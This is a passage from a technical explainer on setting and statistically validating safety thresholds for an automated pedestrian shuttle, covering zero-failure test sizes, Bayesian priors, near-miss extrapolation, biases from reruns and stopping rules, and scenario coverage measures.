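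Now suppose that 1 failure in 1,000 ends in contact and 1 contact in 50 is fatal. Then 1 failure in 50,000 is fatal, and the service exceeds the EU figure four times over while meeting its own threshold exactly. The developer could tighten the limit to 1 in 4,000, or make the shuttle slow down before every crossing so that contacts become rarer and less severe. (The 1 in 1,000 and the 1 in 50 are invented. In a real case they would need evidence of their own, and it would be difficult to get.)

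The developer in the example keeps the limit of 1 in 1,000 for failures to give way, because such failures are common enough to count, and adds a separate claim that limits how often a failure leads to contact and at what speed. The original claim then serves as an early sign of danger, but it doesn't establish by itself that pedestrians are safe. The 1,200 simulated encounters included no failures, so they give no information about how severe a failure would be.

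### Aggregate rates or scenario-by-scenario standards

A threshold on a rate lets good performance in one situation offset bad performance in another. Suppose a tenth of the shuttle's encounters happen at night. If it fails in 1 in 1,800 encounters by day and 1 in 200 by night, its average is 1 in 1,000, which meets the threshold. But someone who crosses only after dark faces nine times the risk of someone who crosses only by day.

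People who favour aggregate rates can reply that what matters is how many people get hurt. If a driverless service injures fewer people than the buses it replaces, it seems perverse to keep it off the road because it handles one unusual situation badly. Unlike a list of scenarios, an aggregate rate also weights each situation by how often it occurs. A vehicle could pass 99 of 100 scenario tests and still be dangerous if the situation it fails comes up every morning.

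People who favour scenario standards can answer that some failures are unacceptable however low the average injury rate. If a shuttle drives into a pedestrian crossing an empty street in plain view, few people would accept a low injury rate elsewhere as an excuse. Scenario tests are also practical before launch, when injury data are scarce.

The European Commission uses both kinds of standard. Alongside the indicative fatality rate, its regulation sets two requirements that don't involve a failure rate. An automated vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h in town traffic must avoid hitting a pedestrian who is in plain view and crossing at up to 5 km/h. For a pedestrian who steps out from behind an obstruction, the vehicle must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h.

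The second of these rules can be much stricter than one based on the model driver described above, who slowed by only about 5 km/h before hitting the pedestrian who appeared 10 metres ahead. But a shuttle travelling at 30 km/h and braking at 6 m/s² needs about 5 metres to slow by 20 km/h, even if it reacts instantly. If a child appears 3 metres ahead, the shuttle cannot comply. A scenario standard therefore needs exact test conditions, including the distance at which the pedestrian becomes visible. The Commission suggests the scenarios of Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, as guidance.

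Favarò and colleagues argue that the choice between the two approaches is a false one because developers need both. They also think that describing the dispute as a clash between two moral theories, one concerned with total outcomes and the other with principles of right conduct, misrepresents what the participants believe. They are probably right that a sensible developer would use both approaches, but this doesn't settle what to do when the two conflict, for example when the vehicle has a lower injury rate than human drivers but keeps failing one pedestrian scenario. For the shuttle, the developer could decide in advance that the limit of 1 in 1,000 must hold at night as well as on average. This would prevent daytime results from hiding a problem after dark, but it would require many more night-time tests.

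### Waymo's twelve readiness criteria

Waymo, a large operator, combines these kinds of threshold in its approval process. In their 2025 paper, Favarò and colleagues list twelve criteria the company uses to decide whether a release is ready. The labels in the last column below simplify the paper's descriptions.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System safety | Whether engineers have finished the safety analyses and met the requirements that follow from them | Process |
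| Cybersecurity | How likely an attack is to succeed, and how much harm it would do | Risk rating |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its checks | Process |
| Collision avoidance testing | Collisions and likely injuries in groups of conflict scenarios, compared with a model driver | Scenario score |
| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles at each severity, compared with human drivers | Rate |
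| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slowings and stranded vehicles, compared with target rates | Rate |
| Rules of the road | Scores in groups of scenarios, events per mile or successes per encounter, and a review of selected events | Scenario score, rate and qualitative |
| Vulnerable road users | Notable events involving pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists, with the relevant results from other criteria | Qualitative |
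| High severity | Coverage of and performance in scenarios that could cause serious injury, and confidence that few remain undiscovered | Scenario-based and qualitative |
| Conservative severity estimates | Whether engineers have dealt with every bug in scope, judged by its worst plausible outcome | Process and risk rating |
| Risk management | Open issues above "very low" risk, and how quickly staff resolve them | Process |
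| Field safety | Hazards that appear in service, and how well the monitoring programme works | Process |

Only two of the twelve criteria are purely rates. About half are mainly process criteria, which concern whether people have completed some work or kept a risk under control. Favarò and colleagues warn against confusing the distinction between process and driving criteria with the one between numbers and judgement. A process criterion can be numerical, such as a count of open issues, and a driving criterion can be qualitative, such as one about vulnerable road users.

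Collision avoidance testing is the clearest example of a scenario score. Waymo compares how its system and the model driver respond when another road user creates a conflict. The model driver, called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), is always sober and looking at the danger. A scenario counts for the system if it does better than the model driver, against it if it does worse, and as neutral if the two are equal. Waymo then grades each group of scenarios against a minimum score that varies by group. A good result in one scenario can therefore offset a bad one in another, so even a scenario score allows some averaging. The amount depends on how broadly Waymo defines the groups.

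The shuttle's claim most resembles the part of the rules-of-the-road criterion that uses success rates per encounter. Waymo would not approve a vehicle on such a rate alone. The vehicle's pedestrian results would also appear in the collision rates, the scenario scores and the qualitative review of vulnerable road users. The shuttle's developer has only one figure, from one simulation report, and no other evidence that could reveal a mistake in it.

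The paper includes none of the targets. Favarò and colleagues explain that industry and regulators will need to agree on minimum benchmarks, but only after discussing more precisely which measures to use. They refer readers to other publications for how Waymo sets some of its targets. Their reasoning is partly convincing, because a number that one company publishes early could become an industry standard before anyone knows whether it measures the right thing. But a company can publish the number it uses without proposing it for everyone else. Without the targets, an outsider can see what Waymo measures but not how good a result has to be, and so can't judge from this paper whether the evidence for any release was sufficient.

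Even with the targets, an outsider could not reproduce the decision mechanically, because Waymo combines the twelve results by judgement. No criterion formally outranks the others, and a single failing indicator seldom determines the outcome, although single events have blocked or restricted deployments. When approving a release, Waymo also decides where it may drive, how quickly it reaches the whole fleet and how many miles the fleet may cover. The mileage cap matters for thresholds because the expected harm is the rate multiplied by the exposure. If the town limited the shuttle to 200 encounters a day for the first few months, the same limit of 1 in 1,000 would allow one failure every five days instead of two failures a day.

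### Matching the rigour of the evidence to the risk

A developer can't and shouldn't apply the same effort to every claim. A claim that the shuttle announces the next stop correctly needs less evidence than the claim about crossings. Drone regulators have a detailed scheme for deciding how much less, called the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). The Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), a group of aviation authorities, publishes SORA, and drone operators use it when they apply for permission to fly.

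The operator first rates the risk to people on the ground, which depends on the drone's size and who is below it, and the risk of meeting a crewed aircraft. Together these ratings give the operation a level from I to VI, which determines how robustly the operator must meet each of the method's safety objectives (24 in version 2.0). One objective is that the designers considered system safety and reliability. It is optional at levels I and II, and the operator must meet it with low robustness at level III, medium at IV and high at V and VI.

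Robustness combines integrity, which is how much safety a measure provides, and assurance, which is how well the operator has shown that it does so. Low assurance requires only the operator's declaration that the measure meets the required integrity. Medium assurance requires the operator to supply supporting evidence, typically from tests or experience, and high assurance requires a check by a competent third party. Robustness is the lower of the two components, so an excellent parachute supported only by the operator's declaration has low robustness. Under version 2.0, a parachute with low robustness does not lower the ground risk rating, one with medium robustness lowers it by one class, and one with high robustness lowers it by two. An operator who wants more credit for a safety measure may therefore need to improve only the evidence.

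By this reasoning, the shuttle's claim about crossings would be at the top of the scale, because a person could die if it is false. Someone independent would have to check the developer's own simulation report. A declaration could be enough for the claim about announcements. The developer might also ask for more than 95% confidence in the claim about collisions.

The scheme has limits as a model for road vehicles. Low, medium and high are ordered categories, and SORA provides no way to convert them into a confidence such as 95%. A drone operator can also reduce the risk by flying over empty fields, while the shuttle has to drive among people. And any scheme that requires less evidence at lower risk gives the applicant a reason to rate the risk low, so the rating should be checked early and sceptically.

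### Fixing the threshold before seeing the results

Suppose the shuttle had failed in two of its 1,200 encounters, and the developer had then announced a limit of 1 in 500. The observed rate, 1 in 600, would be below the limit, but only because the developer chose the limit to fit the result. A developer who always does this will report a pass whether or not the shuttle is safe. The likelihood ratio of such a pass is 1, so it should not change anyone's confidence in the shuttle.

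The definitions leave room for the same mistake in a less obvious form. An engineer who reviews the two failures might decide that one pedestrian was only loitering, so the event was not an encounter, and that the other stepped back out of habit. Each decision may be honest and even correct. But nobody is re-examining the 1,198 successes with equal care, so the corrections can only raise the success rate. Having many measures to choose from also causes trouble. If a developer has ten independent measures, each with a 5% chance of passing a system that should fail, there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes it, and reporting only that one would make the system look successful.

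Favarò and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that safety cases naturally tend towards outcome-reporting bias, the selective reporting of results according to how they turned out. Waymo sets or reconfirms its targets before each evaluation cycle. The specialist responsible for each method recommends a target, a committee of senior leaders reviews it, and a safety board approves it. New measures usually begin as background information for reviewers and become formal criteria later, which gives staff time to learn how a measure behaves before a release depends on it.

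A threshold can turn out to be wrong. The shuttle's developer might discover during testing that failures at crossings cause more serious injuries than expected, and keeping the old limit for the sake of procedure would be foolish. Tightening a limit after seeing the results rarely raises suspicion. To loosen one, the developer should keep the original figure in the safety case, explain the change, and test the new limit on a fresh set of encounters. Fresh encounters are also needed if the developer can't produce a dated document showing that the limit of 1 in 1,000 was set before the 1,200 simulated encounters were run. A reader could still learn something from those 1,200 encounters but should not count them as a pass.

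## Working out how much testing the threshold requires

Suppose the shuttle fails in exactly 1 in 1,000 encounters, so that it sits right on its limit. Its chance of getting through one encounter is 0.999, and its chance of getting through n encounters in a row is 0.999ⁿ. At 95% confidence, such a shuttle may have at most a 5% chance of passing the test. If a pass means no failures at all, the developer can find the length of the test by setting

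(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

When p = 0.001, n is 2,995 encounters. For small p, n ≈ 3/p, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p.

The developer has run only 1,200 encounters. A shuttle with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would complete that many without a failure about 30% of the time, so the record supports the 1 in 1,000 limit with 70% confidence rather than 95%. Solving the same equation for p with n = 1,200 gives an upper bound of about 1 in 400 at 95% confidence, which is two and a half times the limit claimed in the safety case.

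If the developer fixed the limit and the zero-failure rule before testing, it can run another 1,795 encounters and count all 2,995, since the first 1,200 were too few to pass on their own. Otherwise it has to start again.

### Allowing for a failure

A zero-failure test is the shortest one available, but it often rejects good systems. A shuttle that fails once in 10,000 encounters, ten times better than the limit, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995. The developer can plan a longer test that allows one failure. The chance of no failures plus the chance of exactly one must then equal 5%:

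(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05.

| Failures allowed | Encounters needed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 1 in 2,000 | At 1 in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 39% | 97% |

Every test in the table protects the public equally, because a shuttle exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing. The longer tests mainly protect the developer, by making a shuttle that is better than the limit less likely to fail. A shuttle needs to be much better than its limit to have a good chance of passing.

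### What the calculation takes for granted

The formula multiplies the same probability n times, which is valid only if the encounters are independent, the shuttle stays the same, and the developer samples encounters as they would occur in service.

Independence fails most obviously in a simulator. If the 2,995 encounters are really 599 scenes, each run five times with the same outcome, there are only 599 trials and the upper bound is 1 in 200. On real roads, failures can cluster because low sun or heavy rain affects many encounters in a row. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) found that an assessor who doubts independence may eventually lose confidence as clean results accumulate. This is because a very long clean run is also what one would expect from a system that fails in clusters but has not yet met the conditions that trigger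 them. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) found similarly that, for a limit of 1 failure in 100, any doubt about independence made the worst-case confidence rise at first and then fall towards zero, though the fall came later when the doubt was small.

If the shuttle changes during the test, the encounters before and after the change are trials of different systems. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore requires testing on the same software version for a reliability claim. This applies to repairs too, because a bad fix can make a system worse by any amount, as Littlewood and Strigini point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). They add that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be running the system for a long time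 without a failure.

The conditions in which the tests take place matter as well as the number of tests. A shuttle might fail in 1 in 1,800 encounters by day and 1 in 200 by night, with a tenth of its encounters in service happening at night. Its chance of passing is 5% if the tests match that proportion, but 19% if the same number of tests all take place by day.

### The mileage problem

A limit of 1 in 1,000 is easy to test compared with a limit on deaths. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, applied the zero-failure formula to driving. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so p is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile and

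n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover this distance, and would have to do so without a death. A car exactly as safe as the average human driver would have only a 5% chance of passing. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, rather than just show that it is below a limit, the cars would have to drive until they had caused about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

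Injuries are about 70 times more common than deaths, so the same formula requires just under 4 million injury-free miles. A fleet of 2,000 robotaxis on the same schedule would cover 275 million miles in under eight months. But they would be driving among the public, which the test was supposed to justify, and any significant software update in those months would break the assumption of an unchanged system. The mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes Strigini as still endorsing the RAND conclusion, on the assumption that neither the vehicle nor its use changes.

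For the shuttle, the European Commission's indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour would require about 30 million hours without a death. At 100 hours of operation a day, that would take the town about 820 years.

Littlewood and Strigini had reached the general result two decades before RAND. They asked what someone with no prior opinion about a system should believe after it has run for a time t₀ without failing. On their analysis, the probability that it will run for a further time t is

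t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this is one half. A thousand failure-free hours therefore justify only about even odds of another thousand without failure. Civil aircraft requirements allow a critical system less than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours, and even odds of running that long without one would require 10⁹ failure-free hours of observation, or about 114,000 years. By the same reasoning, 1,200 failure-free encounters give the shuttle an even chance of a failure within the next 1,200, which is less than a day's service. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that anyone who claims very high reliability after a feasible test must have believed most of it beforehand. The methods that follow all provide a source for that prior belief, and each adds assumptions that need their own evidence.

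### Using what is known before the test

To apply Bayes' rule to a failure rate, an assessor usually needs a complete probability distribution over all possible rates. Choosing a distribution for convenience may add opinions that nobody can defend. In conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence justifies, then finds the distribution that fits those beliefs and gives the claim the least support.

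Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, before any encounters, that the shuttle fails at most once in 10,000 times. The worst distribution that fits this belief puts the 90% at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 10% just above the limit of 1 in 1,000, where a bad shuttle is hardest to tell from a good one. After n clean encounters, the odds that the shuttle meets its limit are at least

(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.9999 / 0.999)ⁿ.

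The odds must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence, which takes 830 encounters. The answer depends heavily on the starting belief:

| Prior confidence in 1 in 10,000 | Clean encounters needed for 95% | Confidence after 1,200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 830 | 96% |
| 50% | 3,270 | 75% |
| 10% | 5,710 | 25% |

So the 1,200 encounters would be enough for an assessor who could justify a prior confidence of about 87% or more. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) found the same pattern for deaths. Showing that a car was at least as safe as human drivers would take 69 million fatality-free miles with 90% prior confidence that it was 100 times safer than them, and 476 million with 10%, far more than RAND's 275 million.

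The argument now depends on justifying the 90%. Evidence for it might come from a simple, separately verified emergency braking system, or from the record of similar shuttles that the same team built with the same methods. It can't come from the 1,200 encounters, because the assessor would then be counting them twice. Littlewood and Strigini were sceptical that a good development process could justify such strong beliefs, because few teams have enough comparable past products to show that their process works. That scepticism still seems right for a team's first shuttle, but less so once the team has built nine others.

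Under CBI, a single failure greatly increases the amount of testing required. Suppose the assessor also thinks that no shuttle can do better than 1 failure in 100,000 encounters. If one encounter ends in a failure, the number needed at 90% prior confidence rises from 830 to about 5,400, which is more than the ordinary one-failure test requires. After a failure, the worst case is that a good shuttle would be extremely reliable, so a failure would be much more likely with a bad one.

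Salako and Muhammad showed that the amount of testing needed after a failure can depend on how much detail the log records. They analysed a monitor that can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. In one scenario, the monitor makes about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions and then one mistake. To regain 95% confidence, an assessor who knows only that a failure occurred needs roughly 10¹⁰ further correct decisions, while one who accounts for the type of failure needs about 10¹³, or under weaker prior beliefs can't regain it with any number. The assessor with the less detailed log thinks the analysis is cautious when it isn't. The shuttle's developer should therefore record whether each failure was a contact, a close pass or a pedestrian forced to stop.

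CBI can also give partial credit for older evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers an unchanged vehicle that has driven through a winter and will now drive in summer, with the shuttle's limit of 1 in 1,000. The assessor is 80% confident that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 in each season, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. With 200 clean summer scenarios, adding 1,000 clean winter ones raises confidence that the vehicle meets the limit in summer from 84% to about 90%, as much as roughly 120 more summer scenarios would. The example is numerical, not a trial with a real vehicle. The assessor's 90% confidence that summer is no worse is a judgement, which the paper supports by comparing how often adverse conditions occur (14% of scenarios in winter and 9% in summer).

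In *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, Strigini suggests the less demanding goal of predicting safety over the next period of operation instead of the lifetime accident rate. With 90% prior confidence in a much lower accident rate, an accident-free record gives a probability above 94.5% of no accident over a future period five times as long. One accident-free vehicle-year can justify five more, and the resulting six can justify thirty, so the fleet can grow. This approach limits the early risk but gives no guarantee for the life of the fleet.

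### Counting more frequent events

Another approach is to count something that happens more often than the harm, as the shuttle's claim does. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) cites a large American study of everyday driving that recorded hundreds of crashes but thousands of near-crashes.

Researchers call such an event a surrogate. A low rate of surrogates implies a low rate of harm only if the ratio between the two is known and stable. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026), which examines hard braking as an indicator of crash risk on stretches of road, describes a debate in which a surrogate's validity depends on whether it leads to the same conclusions as crash data. A ratio measured on human drivers may not carry over to a machine. A shuttle that often brakes hard for harmless objects will look dangerous, but a failure to detect a pedestrian in dark clothing will not add to the hard-braking count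 because the shuttle will not brake.

In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) used disengagements, which are switches from automated to human control, as a surrogate measure. Waymo had reported 528 of them over 51 months, enough to compare the predictions of eight models with later disengagements. The best estimate was a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. The researchers warned that such models are not suitable for deciding whether a system meets a very low limit on serious failures.

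### Extrapolating from near misses

Extreme-value methods estimate crash frequency without crash data, using the number of near misses and how close each one came. The analyst records a measure such as time to collision, the number of seconds before two road users would collide if neither changed course or speed. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) fits a curve to the closest near misses and extends it to times of zero or less, which represent crashes.

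Extrapolating from near misses can give an estimate of a collision rate too low to measure directly, but the estimate depends heavily on the assumed trend. Suppose that in 100,000 shuttle encounters the time to collision falls below 1 second in 1 in 100, below 0.8 seconds in 1 in 1,000, and below 0.6 seconds in 1 in 10,000. Each step of 0.2 seconds makes the event ten times rarer. If that trend continues for the three remaining steps to zero, the predicted rate of contact is 1 in 10 million. If each of those steps instead makes the event only five times rarer, the rate is eight times higher. Only ten encounters fell below 0.6 seconds, which is too few to tell the two curves apart. With 1,200 encounters, the developer would expect only about one below 0.8 seconds and could not fit a curve.

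According to *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), Anis and colleagues applied the method in 2025 to trajectories from automated vehicles' sensors, estimating crash risk on six road networks in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) reviews studies in which extreme-value predictions agreed with accident statistics and needed far less driving than a hypothesis test. It adds that, for an automated system, the analyst needs at least some knowledge of the system's internal workings. This matters because the curve describes a gradual progression from near misses to crashes, and a pedestrian the system never detects may be hit without any earlier near misses. According to *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026), the calculation also omits dangerous states that never became conflicts.

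### Testing the dangerous cases more often

With importance sampling, the developer tests rare, dangerous situations more often than they occur in service. To correct for this, the developer weights each failure by its situation's frequency in service divided by its frequency in testing.

Suppose a child steps out from behind a parked van in 1% of real encounters, but the developer includes this event in half of 3,000 test encounters. The shuttle fails in 6 of the 1,500 van encounters and in none of the others. Each van failure has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimated overall failure rate is 6 × 0.02 / 3,000, or 1 in 25,000. Ordinary sampling would have included only about 30 van encounters, and probably no failures.

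The low estimate doesn't establish the claim. By the zero-failure formula, 1,500 ordinary encounters without a failure rule out only failure rates above 1 in 500, and ordinary encounters make up 99% of service. The method saves testing only when the developer has other grounds for believing that failures are concentrated in the situations it has chosen. The weights also need evidence, because the estimate triples if vans hide children in 3% of encounters rather than the assumed 1%.

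Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, note that statistical work of this kind has mostly dealt with particular scenarios rather than the whole ODD. They used a simple single-fault model to compare random sampling with spreading tests equally over groups of scenarios. Equal spreading finds a fault confined to one group more readily only if that group is rare enough in service. With 20 groups, it must account for well under 5% of encounters. Neither method was better in general, so a developer who favours hard scenarios needs a reason specific to the system.

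### Adding up the components

Testing parts separately can look as if it takes far fewer trials. Suppose the shuttle detects pedestrians with a camera and a laser scanner, and each misses 1 pedestrian in 100. Showing this for one sensor takes 299 clean trials. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 times, and showing that rate directly would take about 30,000 clean trials.

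Sensors tend to miss the same people. If the camera misses 1 in 100 pedestrians and the scanner misses one in ten of those, perhaps because heavy rain affects both, the two together miss 1 in 1,000. Littlewood and Strigini reported that separately developed versions of a program failed together much more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are difficult for every version. Measuring the overlap directly means testing the combined system, which again requires the original sample size.

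The analyst must also relate the component's error rates to the risk of harm. Salako and Muhammad's monitor might make 50,000 decisions with 2 false alarms and 2 missed dangers, but they acknowledge that their examples do not yet convert such rates into risk per mile or per hour. Component analysis helps find the weak part of a design, but using it in place of system testing requires separate evidence about shared causes of failure and about what happens after a component fails.

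### Stopping, rerunning and discarding

All of these calculations assume that the developer fixed the test in advance and counted everything. People can violate these assumptions without meaning to deceive anyone.

Developers may be tempted, first, to stop testing when the result looks good. Suppose a developer plans 2,995 encounters with no failures, sees one failure, and extends the test to 4,740 encounters because the table allows one failure there. After a second failure, it extends the test again. Each row of the table is valid by itself, but a shuttle with a failure rate right at the limit gets three chances to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from 5% to about 9%. Restarting the count after every failure is worse, because the same shuttle will eventually produce 2,995 clean encounters in a row. This takes about 19,000 encounters on average, which a simulator may get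 through overnight. A reviewer should check the record for a total that doesn't match the test plan, a final batch that ends just after the threshold, or a start date later than the first entries in the simulator's log.

Software developers often rerun failed tests, since a test may fail because of a timing glitch. Suppose that a failed encounter passes half the time when rerun, and that the developer counts a failure only if it happens twice. The recorded failure rate is then half the true one, and a shuttle whose true rate is exactly at the limit passes the 2,995-encounter test 22% of the time. With up to three reruns, it passes 69% of the time. The first result has to count, because an encounter with a real pedestrian can't be rerun. Reruns appear in the log as repeated scenario numbers, usually with a failure first and a pass last, and encounters that passed the first time are seldom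 repeated.

Some runs are invalid, for instance when the simulator crashes before the pedestrian appears. But discarding runs can hide real failures if testers look for faults mainly in the runs that went badly, or if the simulator tends to crash when two objects touch. A reviewer can check how much the exclusions matter by counting them all as failures. If a report has 2,995 clean encounters and 3 discarded ones, this raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 390. Because three runs can decide the result, each needs a specific explanation. Testers should set the rule for discarding runs before the test, and the person who applies it should not know whether the shuttle gave way.

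A developer can make these errors easy to detect by numbering every encounter when it starts and reporting how many passed, failed and were discarded. The shuttle's report gives 1,200 encounters without a failure but not how many the developer started. If the developer started only those 1,200, the bound of 1 in 400 holds, subject to the other assumptions, but if it started 1,260, the reviewer needs to see the other 60.

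## Showing that the tests cover the operating conditions

The 1,200 clean encounters support an upper bound of 1 in 400 only if the developer sampled them in the proportions that occur in service. Suppose a tenth of the town's encounters happen at night and a fifth happen in wet weather, independently, so 2% happen on wet nights. The developer then sorts its 1,200 runs by light and weather.

| Conditions | Share of encounters in service | Clean test runs | Highest failure rate the runs allow, at 95% confidence | What that rate would add to the overall rate |
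| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dry day | 72% | 930 | 0.3% | 0.23% |
| Wet day | 18% | 210 | 1.4% | 0.25% |
| Dry night | 8% | 54 | 5.4% | 0.43% |
| Wet night | 2% | 6 | 39% | 0.79% |

The fourth column comes from the zero-failure formula. Six runs without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 39% on wet nights, which alone would add about 0.8 percentage points to the overall rate, nearly eight times the limit of 1 in 1,000. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety Assessment with Fully Quantified ODDs* also breaks down risk as a sum over the scenarios that make up the ODD. The last column should not be totalled, because a shuttle that failed at the fourth-column rates in all four conditions would complete the 1,200 runs without a failure only about 6 times in a million. A sceptic who assumes nothing about how performance by day relates to performance on a wet night can conclude only that the overall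 failure rate is below about 1 in 127.

Few engineers would believe that the shuttle fails in two out of five encounters on wet nights, but they would be relying on knowledge of its cameras and brakes that the test report doesn't contain. More runs would help, but even with 59 clean encounters on wet nights, those nights could still add up to 0.1% to the failure rate, which is the entire limit. To show that the shuttle meets the limit of 1 in 1,000 in each of the four conditions separately, the developer would need 11,980 clean encounters in total.

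### From operating conditions to test cases

Light and weather are only two of the attributes that matter at a crossing. Developers often look for the others by working through the ODD in layers. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) describes the most widely adopted scheme, from the German research project PEGASUS. Its six layers are the shape of the road; traffic rules and fixtures, such as signs; temporary changes such as roadworks; everything that moves; surrounding conditions such as weather and light; and digital information. ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023) provides a standard taxonomy of attributes that helps engineers link an ODD to test scenarios, but it does not define test procedures for those attributes.

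Engineers then turn the attributes into scenarios. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) distinguishes functional, logical and concrete scenarios, each more specific than the one before. A test case adds what a tester needs to run the scenario and judge the result. BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems* lists the necessary parts of a test case, including an identifier, an objective, inputs, steps, a platform and an expected result.

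| Level | What it contains | Example for the shuttle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ODD attributes | Properties of the surroundings | Darkness, wet paving, parked vehicles, children |
| Functional scenario | A description in words | A child steps out from behind a parked van on a wet night |
| Logical scenario | Parameters with ranges and distributions | Child walks at 0.5 to 2 m/s and appears 5 to 40 metres ahead; shuttle travels at 10 to 30 km/h |
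| Concrete scenario | One value for each parameter | 1.4 m/s, 18 metres, 27 km/h |
| Test case | The concrete scenario with a platform, steps and an expected result | Run in the named simulator; the shuttle must stop at least 1 metre from the child |

Each level can omit part of the ODD. If nobody lists parked vehicles as an attribute, no scenario will include a pedestrian hidden behind one. The logical scenario above includes children, but only at speeds up to 2 m/s, so it leaves out a running child. A reviewer who checks only that "child" appears somewhere in the test plan would miss this omission.

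How engineers organise the attributes also affects what they find. Car makers often use a classification tree, which divides each attribute into classes and builds a test by choosing one class from each. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that an ODD needs something more general than a tree, and favours ontologies, which also record how things relate to each other. An ontology for the shuttle could record that a pedestrian can be hidden only where there is something to hide behind. Engineers would then avoid wasting tests on impossible scenes or counting them as gaps.

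*Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes* (2025) divides a train's ODD into small parts and starts a new scenario wherever a new element appears along the track. The train begins on nearly straight track, reaches the point where the tracks start to branch, and then passes through layouts with more tracks and switches. The shuttle also has a fixed route, so its developer could walk the route and start a new scenario at every crossing with a different layout. This would work well for kerbs and parking bays, which don't move, but not for pedestrians.

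### What "100% coverage" can mean

Scenario coverage is a fraction, and the developer chooses what to count in both the numerator and the denominator. For example, a developer might test four conditions with two values each: day or night, dry or wet, an adult or child pedestrian, and a pedestrian in plain view or hidden behind a parked vehicle. These make 2⁴ = 16 combinations, but five tests can include every pair of values from different conditions, such as night with wet or child with hidden. The same five tests therefore cover 100% of the pairs but only 5 of the 16 combinations.

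| Test | Light | Surface | Pedestrian | View |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Day | Dry | Adult | Plain |
| 2 | Day | Wet | Child | Hidden |
| 3 | Night | Dry | Child | Hidden |
| 4 | Night | Wet | Adult | Hidden |
| 5 | Night | Wet | Child | Plain |

The developer could truthfully report 100% coverage of pairs even though eleven of the sixteen combinations are untested, including a hidden child on a wet night, which is probably the hardest.

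A developer might instead use its five tests on the five most common combinations. To compare the two choices, suppose that a fifth of encounters involve a child, that a twentieth involve a hidden pedestrian, and that the two are again independent.

| Coverage measure | The five pairwise tests | The five most common combinations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single values touched (8) | 100% | 88% |
| Pairs of values touched (24) | 100% | 67% |
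| Triples of values touched (32) | 63% | 47% |
| Full combinations touched (16) | 31% | 31% |
| Share of real encounters that belong to a tested combination | 55% | 92% |

The last row gives coverage weighted by exposure, which is how often each combination occurs in service. The common combinations count most in this measure, although none of them includes a pedestrian hidden from view.

The main argument for pairwise testing is that one or two conditions are enough to trigger many software faults. It also needs few tests. Ten two-valued conditions make 1,024 combinations, but six tests can cover every pair of values. A learned pedestrian detector may behave differently, because darkness, reflections, small size and obstruction each reduce what the camera can see, and the detector might fail only when all four coincide. On the assumed figures, a hidden child on a wet night appears once in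 5,000 encounters, or every two or three days. A shuttle that never detected a child in these conditions would still reach only a fifth of its overall failure limit, so neither the pairwise tests nor the average failure rate would reveal the problem.

Parameters that vary continuously, such as speed and distance, leave even more room for choice. Engineers measure coverage by dividing each parameter's range into bins and counting how many combinations of bins, called cells, contain a test. Suppose the developer samples 1,200 points at random from a logical scenario with five parameters. Two bins per parameter give 32 cells, and the tests almost certainly reach all of them. The same tests cover about 99% of the cells with three bins per parameter, 69% with four, and 1.2% with ten.

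*WM-Cov* (2026), a proposal for measuring test adequacy in driving simulation, defines the coverage of a single dimension as

coverage = admissible bins containing at least one test / all admissible bins.

It applies this formula to six dimensions, including the ODD, the interaction between road users and the type of failure. It then combines the average for single dimensions with coverage of selected pairs, because failures often arise from interactions between the context and how road users behave:

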